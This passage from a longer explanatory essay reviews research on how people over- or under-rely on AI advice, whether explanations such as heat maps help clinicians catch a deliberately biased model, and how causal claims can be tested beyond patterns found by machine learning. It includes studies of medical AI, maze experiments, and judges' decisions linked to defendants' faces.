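Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. One source of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other information. In a study by Klingbeil, Gruetzner and Schreck (2024) that Koch cites, merely knowing advice came from an AI system could lead people to follow it, even when it conflicted with the information in front of them or their own interests. Underreliance can come from overconfidence.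 In a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), those who overestimated their own ability tended to reject advice they should have taken.

Many researchers call reliance appropriate if a person accepts a model's output when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) object that nobody can apply this standard until the outcome is known. Suppose two loan applicants have identical records and a model predicts that both will repay. If only one does, the lender's reliance on the model was appropriate for that applicant and inappropriate for the other, even though the lender could not have told them apart beforehand.

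Fok prefers to judge the strategy, and considers reliance appropriate if the person can expect the system to do better than they would. If people are right 60% of the time and the system is right 99.999% of the time, someone who is unsure should follow the system, and this is still good advice in the rare case where the system is wrong.

A team that always follows its more accurate member can never do better than that member. Doing better than both the person and the model, which researchers call complementary performance, requires knowing which cases the model is likely to get wrong. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* reports complementary performance on chest X-rays of patients who might have acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The model was more accurate on the easier images and physicians on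 the difficult ones, and the model was generally better at recognising when it was unsure. Letting the model read every X-ray first and pass the uncertain ones to physicians gave better results than either achieved alone.

Invented numbers show how this can work:

| Who decides | 70 X-rays where the model is confident | 30 where it is unsure | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 95% right | 60% right | 84.5% right |
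| Physician | 88% right | 75% right | 84.1% right |
| Model for the 70, physician for the 30 | 95% right | 75% right | 89% right |

This arrangement works even if nobody understands the model, as long as the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. Developers can test this on past cases.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Explanations should help most when a model has a serious fault. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

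The clinicians assessed two patients without help and six with a model's ratings. The ratings came from a reasonably accurate model for three of the six, and from a model the researchers had deliberately biased for the other three. One biased model, for example, gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

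About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps of the regions that had influenced the model. For the biased model, the heat maps could highlight bones, because low bone density is a sign of old age. Pneumonia is a lung infection, so highlighted bones were a fairly obvious warning.

| What clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points |
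| Accurate model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps reduced the damage from the biased model by only 2.3 points (the table's figures are rounded), which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heat maps may have done some harm or prevented more than half of the damage. A hospital that counts on heat maps to protect patients from a biased model therefore has little evidence that they will, although the experiment doesn't show that they are useless.

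The biased model hurt clinicians' performance much more than the accurate model helped it. If these averages held in practice and more than about 20% of the ratings were biased in this way (2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3)), clinicians would do better without the ratings. With heat maps, the threshold would be about 33%.

Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A doctor who sees a highlighted collarbone may not know whether the model is using it to estimate age or whether the heat map is imprecise. Each clinician saw only three biased ratings, so they had little chance to notice a repeated fault. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the researchers wrote that clinicians may not be able to serve as a failsafe against flawed AI.

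Regulators partly depend on that failsafe. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and stay aware of automation bias. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amendment had moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

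### Reading the evidence

A heat map only describes the model, but if the model's evidence is something people can read, a reviewer can check the evidence itself. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people review a language model's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. Participants saw the model's verdict, true or false, and its level of certainty, and they could open the two documents it had used. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

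One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the model was more or less certain. A third group read only a restatement of the verdict and the certainty.

| Explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |

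The groups did not differ significantly. Participants in every group could somewhat distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones, but overall they used more than a third of the wrong ones.

The explanations did lead people to read less. In the group without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Some people apparently used the explanation as a summary instead of reading everything. They don't seem to have made many more mistakes as a result here, but that depends on the summary being fair.

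Participants said they had used the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, more often than any other source of information. But everyone could open the documents, so we can't tell from the experiment how much access to them reduced overreliance. Warren and colleagues put the documents on the same screen, which probably encouraged people to use them. Almost everyone opened some, whereas in earlier studies only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to sources. Choosing "more research" was also easy, because participants didn't then have to do the research.

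Even when people could read the documents, they judged the story partly by how it looked. The researchers had left out the names of the sources, so some participants treated the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. When a model bases its prediction on a thousand weak cues instead of documents, a reviewer has no documents to read.

### When checking is cheap

Explanations do reduce overreliance when they make an answer much easier to check than to work out. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues showed this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). Participants had to find which of four exits connected to the start, and a simulated AI system suggested one. Its suggestions were right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people achieved alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw a line from the start to the suggested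 exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the line went through a wall.

The line reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. A small maze is easy to solve anyway, so the line saves little work. In a large one, following the line and looking for a wall takes far less effort than searching for the exit.

In a second experiment, the system described the path in words, such as "left, up, right". People got the same information but had to trace the path through the maze themselves, and they relied on wrong suggestions about as much as people who got no explanation. People overrelied less when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is often a choice about how much effort to make, not an unavoidable bias.

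They also tried colouring the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. But only 15 people saw this version, with three wrong suggestions each. It is also hard to see how this method could work outside the laboratory, since a system that could detect where its answer went wrong could correct it.

Fok argues more generally that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Readers can verify that Einstein was born in Ulm if they are shown a sentence from a trustworthy encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. But they can't verify that a reviewer liked a film from the highlighted words of praise in the review, because the rest of it may be scathing.

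The paper lists 29 results from earlier studies. In five of them, on tasks that included mazes and trivia questions, people who saw explanations did better than both people alone and the AI system alone. All five used explanations that let people verify the system's answer. The explanations in the other 24 did not, and most of them showed which features or words had been important. In 21 of these 24, people who saw explanations failed to beat the better of the two, people alone or the system alone. In the other three they succeeded, but people also succeeded when they saw only the system's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the results were already available, so it is not an independent test of their theory.

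Even in a maze, how much a drawn route helps depends on the question. A line through a wall shows only that this route is wrong, and another route may exist. Fok suspects a single line would also help little if people had to find the exit with the shortest route, because they would still have to work out the routes to the other exits.

Reviewers usually can't verify risk predictions. No explanation can show whether a person will still be unemployed in a year, and a list of features contains nothing that would confirm the prediction. At best, the list reveals an obvious fault, such as a diagnosis of lung cancer based on something outside the lung. According to Fok, this rarely helps, because models often make mistakes for plausible reasons and are sometimes right when their reasons look wrong. A reviewer who spots a bad reason still has to work out the correct answer.

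Some doctors nevertheless gain from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists judged skin lesions with a model's help. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless lesions, rose from 79.9% with the model's predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations added (p = 0.013). Individually, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 showed no change. The explanations used features that dermatologists themselves look for, so a doctor could check whether a feature was present in the lesion.

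Other studies found less benefit from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, a model's predictions raised doctors' balanced accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, but adding explanations made no further significant difference (p = 0.34). *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not significant. In all three studies, any gain from the explanations was small, and doctors can get most of the benefit of a good model from its predictions.

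### Deciding first

A reviewer can also commit to an answer before seeing the model's. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, a term that also covers similar measures such as making people wait for the advice. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, an earlier study found that cognitive forcing made people accept fewer wrong predictions but also fewer right ones. Participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, which may make such measures hard to introduce at work.

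When a model is accurate, rejecting a few more of its right answers can cancel out the benefit of a large reduction in overreliance. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly, and people accept 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. They get 72 questions right by accepting the model's answer and 8 by rejecting it, for a total of 80. If deciding before they see the model's answer lowers these acceptance rates to 85% and 40%, overreliance falls by a third, but they still get 80 questions right (68 + 12).

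Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured how well people's reliance on advice matched its quality. Interventions such as explanations improved this match in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies tested novices, so the findings may not apply well to experienced doctors or counsellors.

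In most of these studies, participants answered, saw the advice and then answered again. Researchers also need the first answer to tell whether someone followed the model or would have said the same thing anyway.

Asking a reviewer to decide before seeing the model's prediction preserves what the reviewer knows independently of the model, such as that the professor has broken his leg. Someone who sees the prediction and a good explanation first may never think to mention the leg. Deciding first won't reveal a pattern that the reviewer can't see, and when the reviewer's answer differs from the model's, the reviewer still has to work out which one to believe.

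### Trusting a track record

Reviewers who can't check an output may still have good reason to accept it. The philosopher Alex John London (2019) points out that doctors routinely use treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they prescribe lithium for mood disorders although it is still unclear why it works. Evidence that patients got better justified both. London adds that medical theories about mechanisms have often turned out to be wrong, so a plausible explanation can't replace testing. He concludes that careful validation of a medical AI system's accuracy matters more than an explanation.

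Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) give this idea a philosophical basis. They draw on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone who reads a thermometer can have a justified belief about the temperature without knowing how the thermometer works. Durán and Formanek apply this view to computer simulations too complex for anyone to follow step by step, and propose four grounds for trusting one: tests of the program and its results, checks that the results hold up when assumptions change, a history of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts. Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) later applied the approach to medical algorithms.

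*To explain or not to explain?* reports a similar argument that clinicians care more about whether information comes from a trustworthy source than about how it was produced. Afroogh and colleagues want qualified experts to test predictions against real outcomes and certify systems that perform well. In their terms, a person can rely on a system because it performs consistently, without understanding how it works.

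This defence fits the experiments better than the hope that reviewers will catch errors by reading explanations. It also fits the older studies in which simple formulas matched or beat experts.

### What a record covers

A model's record justifies trust only in cases like those it contains. Suppose a model was right for 950 of 1,000 patients, which gives a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy of about 94% to 96%. If 20 of those patients had a rare condition, the model could still have been wrong about all of them. *From Algorithm to Bedside* therefore tells clinicians to ask whether a study included patients like theirs, what it compared the model with, and who is harmed when the model is wrong.

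Conditions can also change after a model is tested. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, and one of its strong predictors was a visit from a priest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that priests visit 50 patients and 45 of them die, so a visit means a 90% risk of death. If the hospital then starts offering a visit to every patient, and one patient in ten dies, a visit means a risk of only 10%. The old records were accurate, but they predate the change. An explanation that lists the model's predictors can help, because staff who see priest visits on the list will know to watch for such a change.

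Keeping the priest away won't save anyone either. A record of correct predictions supports further predictions, but it doesn't show what changing a feature would do. Doctors tested aspirin by giving it to people and comparing them with people who didn't get it, so its record shows the effect of an intervention, even though nobody knew the mechanism. A predictive model's record usually compares its output with what happened under the usual care.

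The closer counterpart to a drug trial would be an experiment that randomly assigned some wards to use the model and others not to. If patients did better on the wards that used it, that would justify using the model on similar wards, whether or not anyone understood it. But it wouldn't show that changing any particular feature helps. The only evidence for the pneumonia models was their record of predictions, which is why the asthma rule could be correct and still dangerous.

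Once people act on a model's predictions, its accuracy also becomes harder to judge. If a model predicts that a patient has a high risk of dying and doctors respond with treatment that saves the patient, the prediction looks like a mistake. A model that helped in many such cases would appear to be getting less accurate.

### Link uncertainty

A model's good record can justify believing its predictions without giving any understanding of why things happen. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it is supposed to be about limits this understanding more than the model's opacity, which is usually blamed. She calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty.

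In her view, opacity alone is often harmless. A program can calculate factorials (such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) in several ways, and people can understand what it calculates without knowing which one the programmer chose. A network that recognises skin cancer is far more complicated, but doctors have long known that the appearance of a lesion is related to the disease. This independent evidence supports the link between the network's inputs and its predictions.

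Sullivan contrasts this with a network that researchers trained to predict people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. The researchers suggested that it had picked up effects of prenatal hormones. But there was little independent evidence for that explanation, and the network could also have used grooming or the way people photograph themselves. Both networks are opaque, and their accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right.

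The asthma rule also supports Sullivan's point. It was fully transparent, but reading it did not show why asthma was associated with a lower risk. Similarly, a complete description of the network trained on knee X-rays would not have provided a reason to think that knees reveal who drinks beer.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart (2022) object that opacity still matters, because people can't explain a phenomenon with a model they don't understand. Opacity also makes it harder to look for evidence of a link, because researchers need some idea of what the model responds to. They are still working this out for the networks that recognise race in chest X-rays. With the heart scans, they could start asking about body fat only after finding out which parts of the image the network used.

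## From a found pattern to a tested causal claim

Once researchers know what a model responds to, they can ask whether changing it would change the outcome. They can't determine this from the records the model learned from alone. In the penthouse example, three worlds produced the same records but differed in how a free penthouse would affect someone's pay. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that this problem is general, a result known as the causal hierarchy theorem.

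### What observation leaves open

The theorem is about worlds in which a rule, or mechanism, sets the value of each variable. The rule can depend on other variables and on hidden background factors. An intervention replaces the rule for one variable with a fixed value. According to the theorem, observational data almost never determine the answers to all questions about interventions, and experiments almost never determine the answers to all questions about what would have happened otherwise. Here, "almost never" means that a world picked at random has zero probability of being an exception.

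Observational data alone can never establish the effects of every intervention, because a different causal system could always produce the same data but respond differently to some intervention. If any of the measured variables are associated, a single hidden factor could determine all of them and produce the same data. No measured variable would then affect another, so setting one would leave the rest unchanged.

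Observational data can lack much of the information needed to answer questions about interventions. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of worlds with n variables in which a fixed amount of information is enough to answer every observational question, however large n is. Answering every question about interventions takes an amount that grows with n², even with infinite observational data. This is a worst case, and real problems may be easier.

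Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference is still possible despite the theorem. The theorem means that an experiment or an assumption about how the world works has to supply the missing part. Bareinboim (2025) describes the task as having three inputs: a causal question, a set of assumptions and some data. Before estimating the answer, researchers need to find out whether the assumptions and data together are enough to compute it. They call this step identification.

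### Why random assignment works

In an experiment on penthouses, a coin flip would decide who gets one. Having rich parents can't affect the coin flip, so people with rich parents would make up about the same share of both groups. The same goes for every other confounder, including those nobody has thought of or measured. If the group with penthouses then earned more, the penthouse would be the only systematic difference that could explain it.

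The groups can still differ by chance. Suppose half of all people have rich parents. With 500 people in each group, the shares with rich parents will be within about 6 percentage points of each other 19 times out of 20. With 10 in each, they will differ by 40 points or more about one time in nine. Larger groups reduce these chance differences, and confidence intervals account for them.

Random assignment has other limits. Researchers can't randomly assign some possible causes, such as asthma or having rich parents. Participants may also drop out, and the result applies most directly to people and conditions like those in the trial.

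When the data come from a randomised trial, a pattern that a machine finds can be evidence of an effect even if nobody understands the model. *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (2025) applies this idea to text. Suppose a school assigns tutoring at random and collects essays from all its students. A model learns to tell the tutored students' essays from the others, and researchers test it on essays it has not seen. They then shuffle the group labels many times to see how often a model does as well by chance. If that rarely happens, the result is evidence that tutoring changed something about the essays. The networks that guessed who drinks beer could use the clinic as a shortcut, but random assignment does not depend on which clinic someone goes to. The test doesn't show what changed, or whether the essays got better.

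Searching a trial for the people who benefit most is riskier. Imai and Li (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning*, warn that learning programs may misjudge how a treatment's effect differs between people when there are many variables and few participants. If a drug does nothing for anyone and researchers test it separately in 20 groups of patients at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that it will appear to help or harm at least one group. *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce* (2025) describes a way to search experimental data for thousands of possible effects at once, leaving experts to interpret and test the findings afterwards.

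### Adjusting for a confounder

When an experiment isn't possible, researchers can compare people who have the same value of the confounder. Take the Common-cause world, let Z be "has rich parents", and suppose that the 1,000 records now include it:

| Rich parents | Penthouse | People | With a high salary | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 450 | 405 | 90% |
| Yes | No | 50 | 45 | 90% |
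| No | Yes | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| No | No | 450 | 45 | 10% |

If Z is the only confounder, this formula gives the effect of an intervention, with the sum running over the values z of Z:

P(Y given do(X)) = Σ P(Y given X, Z=z) × P(Z=z)

P(Y=1 given do(X=1)) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5

P(Y=1 given do(X=0)) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5

Among the tenants, 82% earn a high salary because 90% have rich parents. The formula instead weights people with rich parents by their share of the whole population, which is 50%, and the apparent effect of the penthouse disappears.

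If the records don't include Z, nobody can use the formula, and the figures stay at 82% with a penthouse and 18% without. A rough measure of Z only partly corrects them. Suppose the records show whether someone went to a private school, and this matches whether they have rich parents 90% of the time, regardless of their housing and pay. Adjusting for the school gives 70% with a penthouse and 30% without, so more than half of the false effect remains.

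Adjustment also needs cases to compare. If doctors had admitted every pneumonia patient with asthma, the records would contain none who had been sent home, and no adjustment could reveal how such patients would have fared there. A model might still produce an estimate, but it would be extrapolating from other patients.

Adjusting for the wrong variable can hide a real effect. In the chain world, X causes Z and Z causes Y. Perhaps people in penthouses meet rich neighbours (Z), who find them better jobs. The table would contain the same numbers and the formula would again give 0.5 and 0.5, but a free penthouse would raise the probability of a high salary from 0.18 to 0.82. The penthouse affects salary only through the neighbours, so comparing people with the same kind of neighbours removes its entire effect. Adjusting for something that X and Y both cause can instead create an association,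 as happened in the clinic where broken wrists seemed to prevent kidney stones.

Whether to adjust for Z therefore depends on what causes Z, and the table doesn't contain that information.

### Working out the causal graph

Causal discovery programs try to recover some of this information from the data. They represent a world as a graph, in which an arrow from X to Y means that X directly affects Y. A standard method, developed by Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, works like this:

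1. Connect every pair of variables.
2. Remove the connection between two variables if they are independent, or become independent among cases with the same value of some other variables.
3. Use the results of these tests to decide which way some of the arrows point.

Three variables allow 25 graphs without loops. In the table, penthouses and pay are associated, but the association disappears among people with the same Z. Only three graphs fit this:

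- X → Z → Y
- X ← Z → Y
- X ← Z ← Y

The tests rule out the graph in which X and Y both cause Z, because X and Y would then be unrelated in the full data. They can't separate the other three graphs, which imply the same independences, but an experiment that sets Z from outside could. Only Y would respond in the first graph, both X and Y in the second, and only X in the third. Narrowing the candidates matters more when there are many variables, since ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs.

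The basic method assumes that the data include every common cause of the measured variables. It also assumes faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only when the graph implies it, not because effects cancel out. The two drugs that cancel each other out violate this assumption. The program would find no association between either drug and recovery and would remove both arrows, although the drugs completely determine who recovers. The tests also have to be reliable. A cue that is right 52% of the time usually fails a significance test in 1,000 cases, so the program would often miss a real but weak effect.

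Stronger assumptions can narrow the choice further. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) points out that the direction of an arrow may be recoverable if the random variation in the data takes a suitable form. The answer then depends on whether that assumption is right.

### Machine learning inside a causal estimate

Adjusting for one yes/no confounder takes a table with four rows. With 30 of them, nearly every row would be empty, as with the form of 30 yes/no questions. Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues (2018) proposed double machine learning to deal with this. In its simplest form, the method has four steps:

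1. Train a model to predict the outcome Y from the confounders.
2. Train another model to predict X, the supposed cause, from the same confounders.
3. Subtract each prediction from the actual value. This leaves the parts of Y and X that the confounders don't predict.
4. Measure how much the remainder of Y rises with the remainder of X. This is the estimated effect.

In step 3, each model makes predictions only for people it did not train on, because if it had memorised their cases, there would be almost no difference between its predictions and the actual values. Using two models also makes the estimate less sensitive to their errors. The bias depends roughly on the product of the two models' errors, which is much smaller than either error when both are small.

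The method's accuracy depends on the list of confounders. In the common-cause world, if the list includes Z, the remainders are unrelated and the estimated effect is 0, which is correct. If Z is missing, the best possible prediction is 0.5 for everyone, and the estimated effect is 0.64 (the difference between 0.82 and 0.18). In the chain world, including Z gives an estimated effect of 0, but the true effect is 0.64. The models already predict as well as possible from the variables they are given, so a better learner would not change these results.

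Researchers can check such estimates where an experiment also exists. *RCTs Against the Machine* compares estimates that three learning programs made from non-experimental data with the results of a randomised experiment on electricity prices. It concludes that such estimates can be useful when a full trial isn't feasible, particularly for energy demand. Electricity is probably a favourable case, because a household's past use is a good guide to what it would have used at the normal price. Hospital records rarely offer such a good guide to how a patient would have fared without a treatment.

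### When an attribution points to a cause

Assumptions can also give an explanation of a model a causal reading. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, studied a simple attribution. They switch a yes/no feature from 0 to 1, keep all other features the same, and average the change in the model's prediction over all cases. They proved that this average differs from zero for direct causes of the outcome, and only for those, under these conditions:

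- The data are faithful to the causal graph.
- The model reproduces the true probability of the outcome given the features.
- There are no unobserved variables.
- None of the features is a consequence of the outcome.

The last condition fails if people rent a penthouse because they earn a lot. The third fails in the common-cause world if Z is left out. A feature with an attribution of zero can still affect pay. In the chain world, X affects pay only through Z, so a model that receives both doesn't use X. The penthouse then gets an attribution of zero, although giving someone a penthouse would raise their pay.

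Cheng and colleagues tested this on artificial data with known causes. When no variables were hidden, the features with non-zero values matched the direct causes almost perfectly. When some variables were hidden, the match fell to about 84% at worst if each hidden direct cause had a cause or effect among the features, and to about 69% if some had neither. These scores are hard to interpret because the formula in their paper can't give a value below 100%. Cheng and colleagues probably meant the share of true causes that the method found, which would not count false alarms.

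They also trained two models on simulated car insurance records, and both were 98.6% accurate. In the logistic regression, the six variables with the highest attributions were all direct causes of the cost. In the random forest, two of the top five were not. Someone who already knows the causes can use the attributions to choose the better model, but someone still looking for the causes can't, and the models' equal accuracy doesn't help them choose.

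### Defendants' faces and judges' decisions

A pattern can also serve as a hypothesis to test. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) developed a procedure for this and applied it to American judges' decisions about whether defendants wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, these decisions should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or commit another crime.

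Using data on 51,751 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, they trained a network to predict from the police photograph alone whether a judge would jail the defendant. Its AUC was only 0.625, but judges' decisions are hard to predict from any data, and the photograph accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of what was predictable. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest predicted chance of jail 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The difference in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was 4.8 points.

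Age, sex, race, skin colour and facial features psychologists already knew about, such as looking trustworthy, explained only 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions. The predictions therefore depended on something else as well, but nobody could name it.

Ludwig and Mullainathan used a program that generates realistic faces and changed each face gradually in the direction that raised the network's prediction. In one example, the predicted chance of jail rose from 13% to 41%. Comparing photographs of real defendants would not have helped much, because any two real faces differ in many irrelevant ways. They first tried the method on age, a feature they already knew. People who saw the resulting pairs of faces picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

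Then 54 people each looked at 50 pairs of faces that differed in the predicted chance of jail. For each pair, they guessed which defendant the judge would jail and then learned whether they were right. Their accuracy rose from about chance to 67% after 30 pairs, while accuracy stayed at 51.4% among people who saw pairs of real photographs. Asked what differed between the faces, nearly 40% described how well-groomed the person was. Ludwig and Mullainathan had outsiders name the difference because researchers might see their own ideas in the pictures.

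Another 343 people rated the real photographs for grooming without knowing the predictions. Better-groomed defendants had lower predicted chances of jail. The researchers then trained a new network on detained and released defendants who looked equally well-groomed, and repeated the procedure. This time about 22% of people named a wide or full face.

Both features predicted judges' decisions. A one-standard-deviation increase in grooming was associated with a 2.0-percentage-point lower chance of jail, and the same increase in fullness of face with a 2.8-point lower chance. Together the features explained only 0.6% of the variation in the decisions. After the researchers controlled for demographics, known facial features and people's guesses, the association for fullness of face hardly changed, but the one for grooming fell by half and was only borderline significant. The main results were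 similar in 19,009 cases that the researchers had set aside until the journal accepted the paper.

### What the faces left unproved

All of this is still association. A person arrested while drunk may look dishevelled, and the police report may also make them sound unreliable. The judge can read that report, but the network's input did not include it.

Ludwig and Mullainathan controlled for some possible confounders, including drug problems, mental health and poverty, and the associations remained. But they measured these mostly by strangers' impressions of a photograph. Such rough measures can leave much of a confounder's influence in place, as the private school did in the penthouse example.

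The researchers also ran an experiment in which online participants saw pairs of artificial faces, each with a criminal record, and chose whom they would jail. Both the records and the changes to the faces were assigned at random, so a face gave no clue to the person's record. Participants were more likely to jail people who looked less well-groomed or had thinner faces. The effect of grooming was as large as that of moving someone up 4 percentile points in the ranking of predicted rearrest risk, and the effect of face shape was as large as that of moving them up 6.

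This is good evidence that changing a face in these ways affects how ordinary people choose in a simulated hearing. But the participants were not judges, their choices sent nobody to jail, and the program may have changed other aspects of the faces too. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that only an experiment in real courts could settle the question. They suggest changing defendants' grooming before a hearing, or varying the size of the screen in courts where defendants appear by video.

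Experiments are much easier in a laboratory. Jonathan Stokes and colleagues (2020) trained a network on 2,335 molecules whose effect on the bacterium *E. coli* they had measured, and used it to rank thousands of others. They then tested the 99 most promising, and 51 stopped the bacteria from growing. One, halicin, also cured infections in mice. The training data already came from experiments, since someone had added each molecule to a dish of bacteria. Even so, almost half of the network's best candidates failed, and the researchers could find this out only by testing them.

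### What to tell a reviewer

Pairing each output with a short account of the evidence behind it would let a reviewer see which causal claims have support. For the pneumonia and mug-shot models, it could look like this:

| | Pneumonia model | Mug-shot model |
|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | Whether a patient dies under the usual care | Whether a judge jails a defendant |
| Data | Past patients, including people with asthma who often got intensive care | Arrests in one county from 2017 to 2020 |
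| Tempting causal claim | Asthma patients are safe at home | Looking well-groomed keeps people out of jail |
| Test of that claim | None | Randomly altered faces changed the choices of online participants, but nobody tested judges |

The last row matters most to someone who wants to change an outcome. A hospital manager who reads "none" knows that the model's accuracy is no reason to send asthma patients home. A defence lawyer might reasonably advise a client to shave before the hearing, since shaving is easy and may help. A new court policy would be much harder to justify on the same evidence.

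An account like this is more specific than the warning Law and colleagues added to their scatterplots, because the reviewer can see from it which claim to doubt and why. Another experiment like theirs could test whether reviewers would use it better than a general warning.
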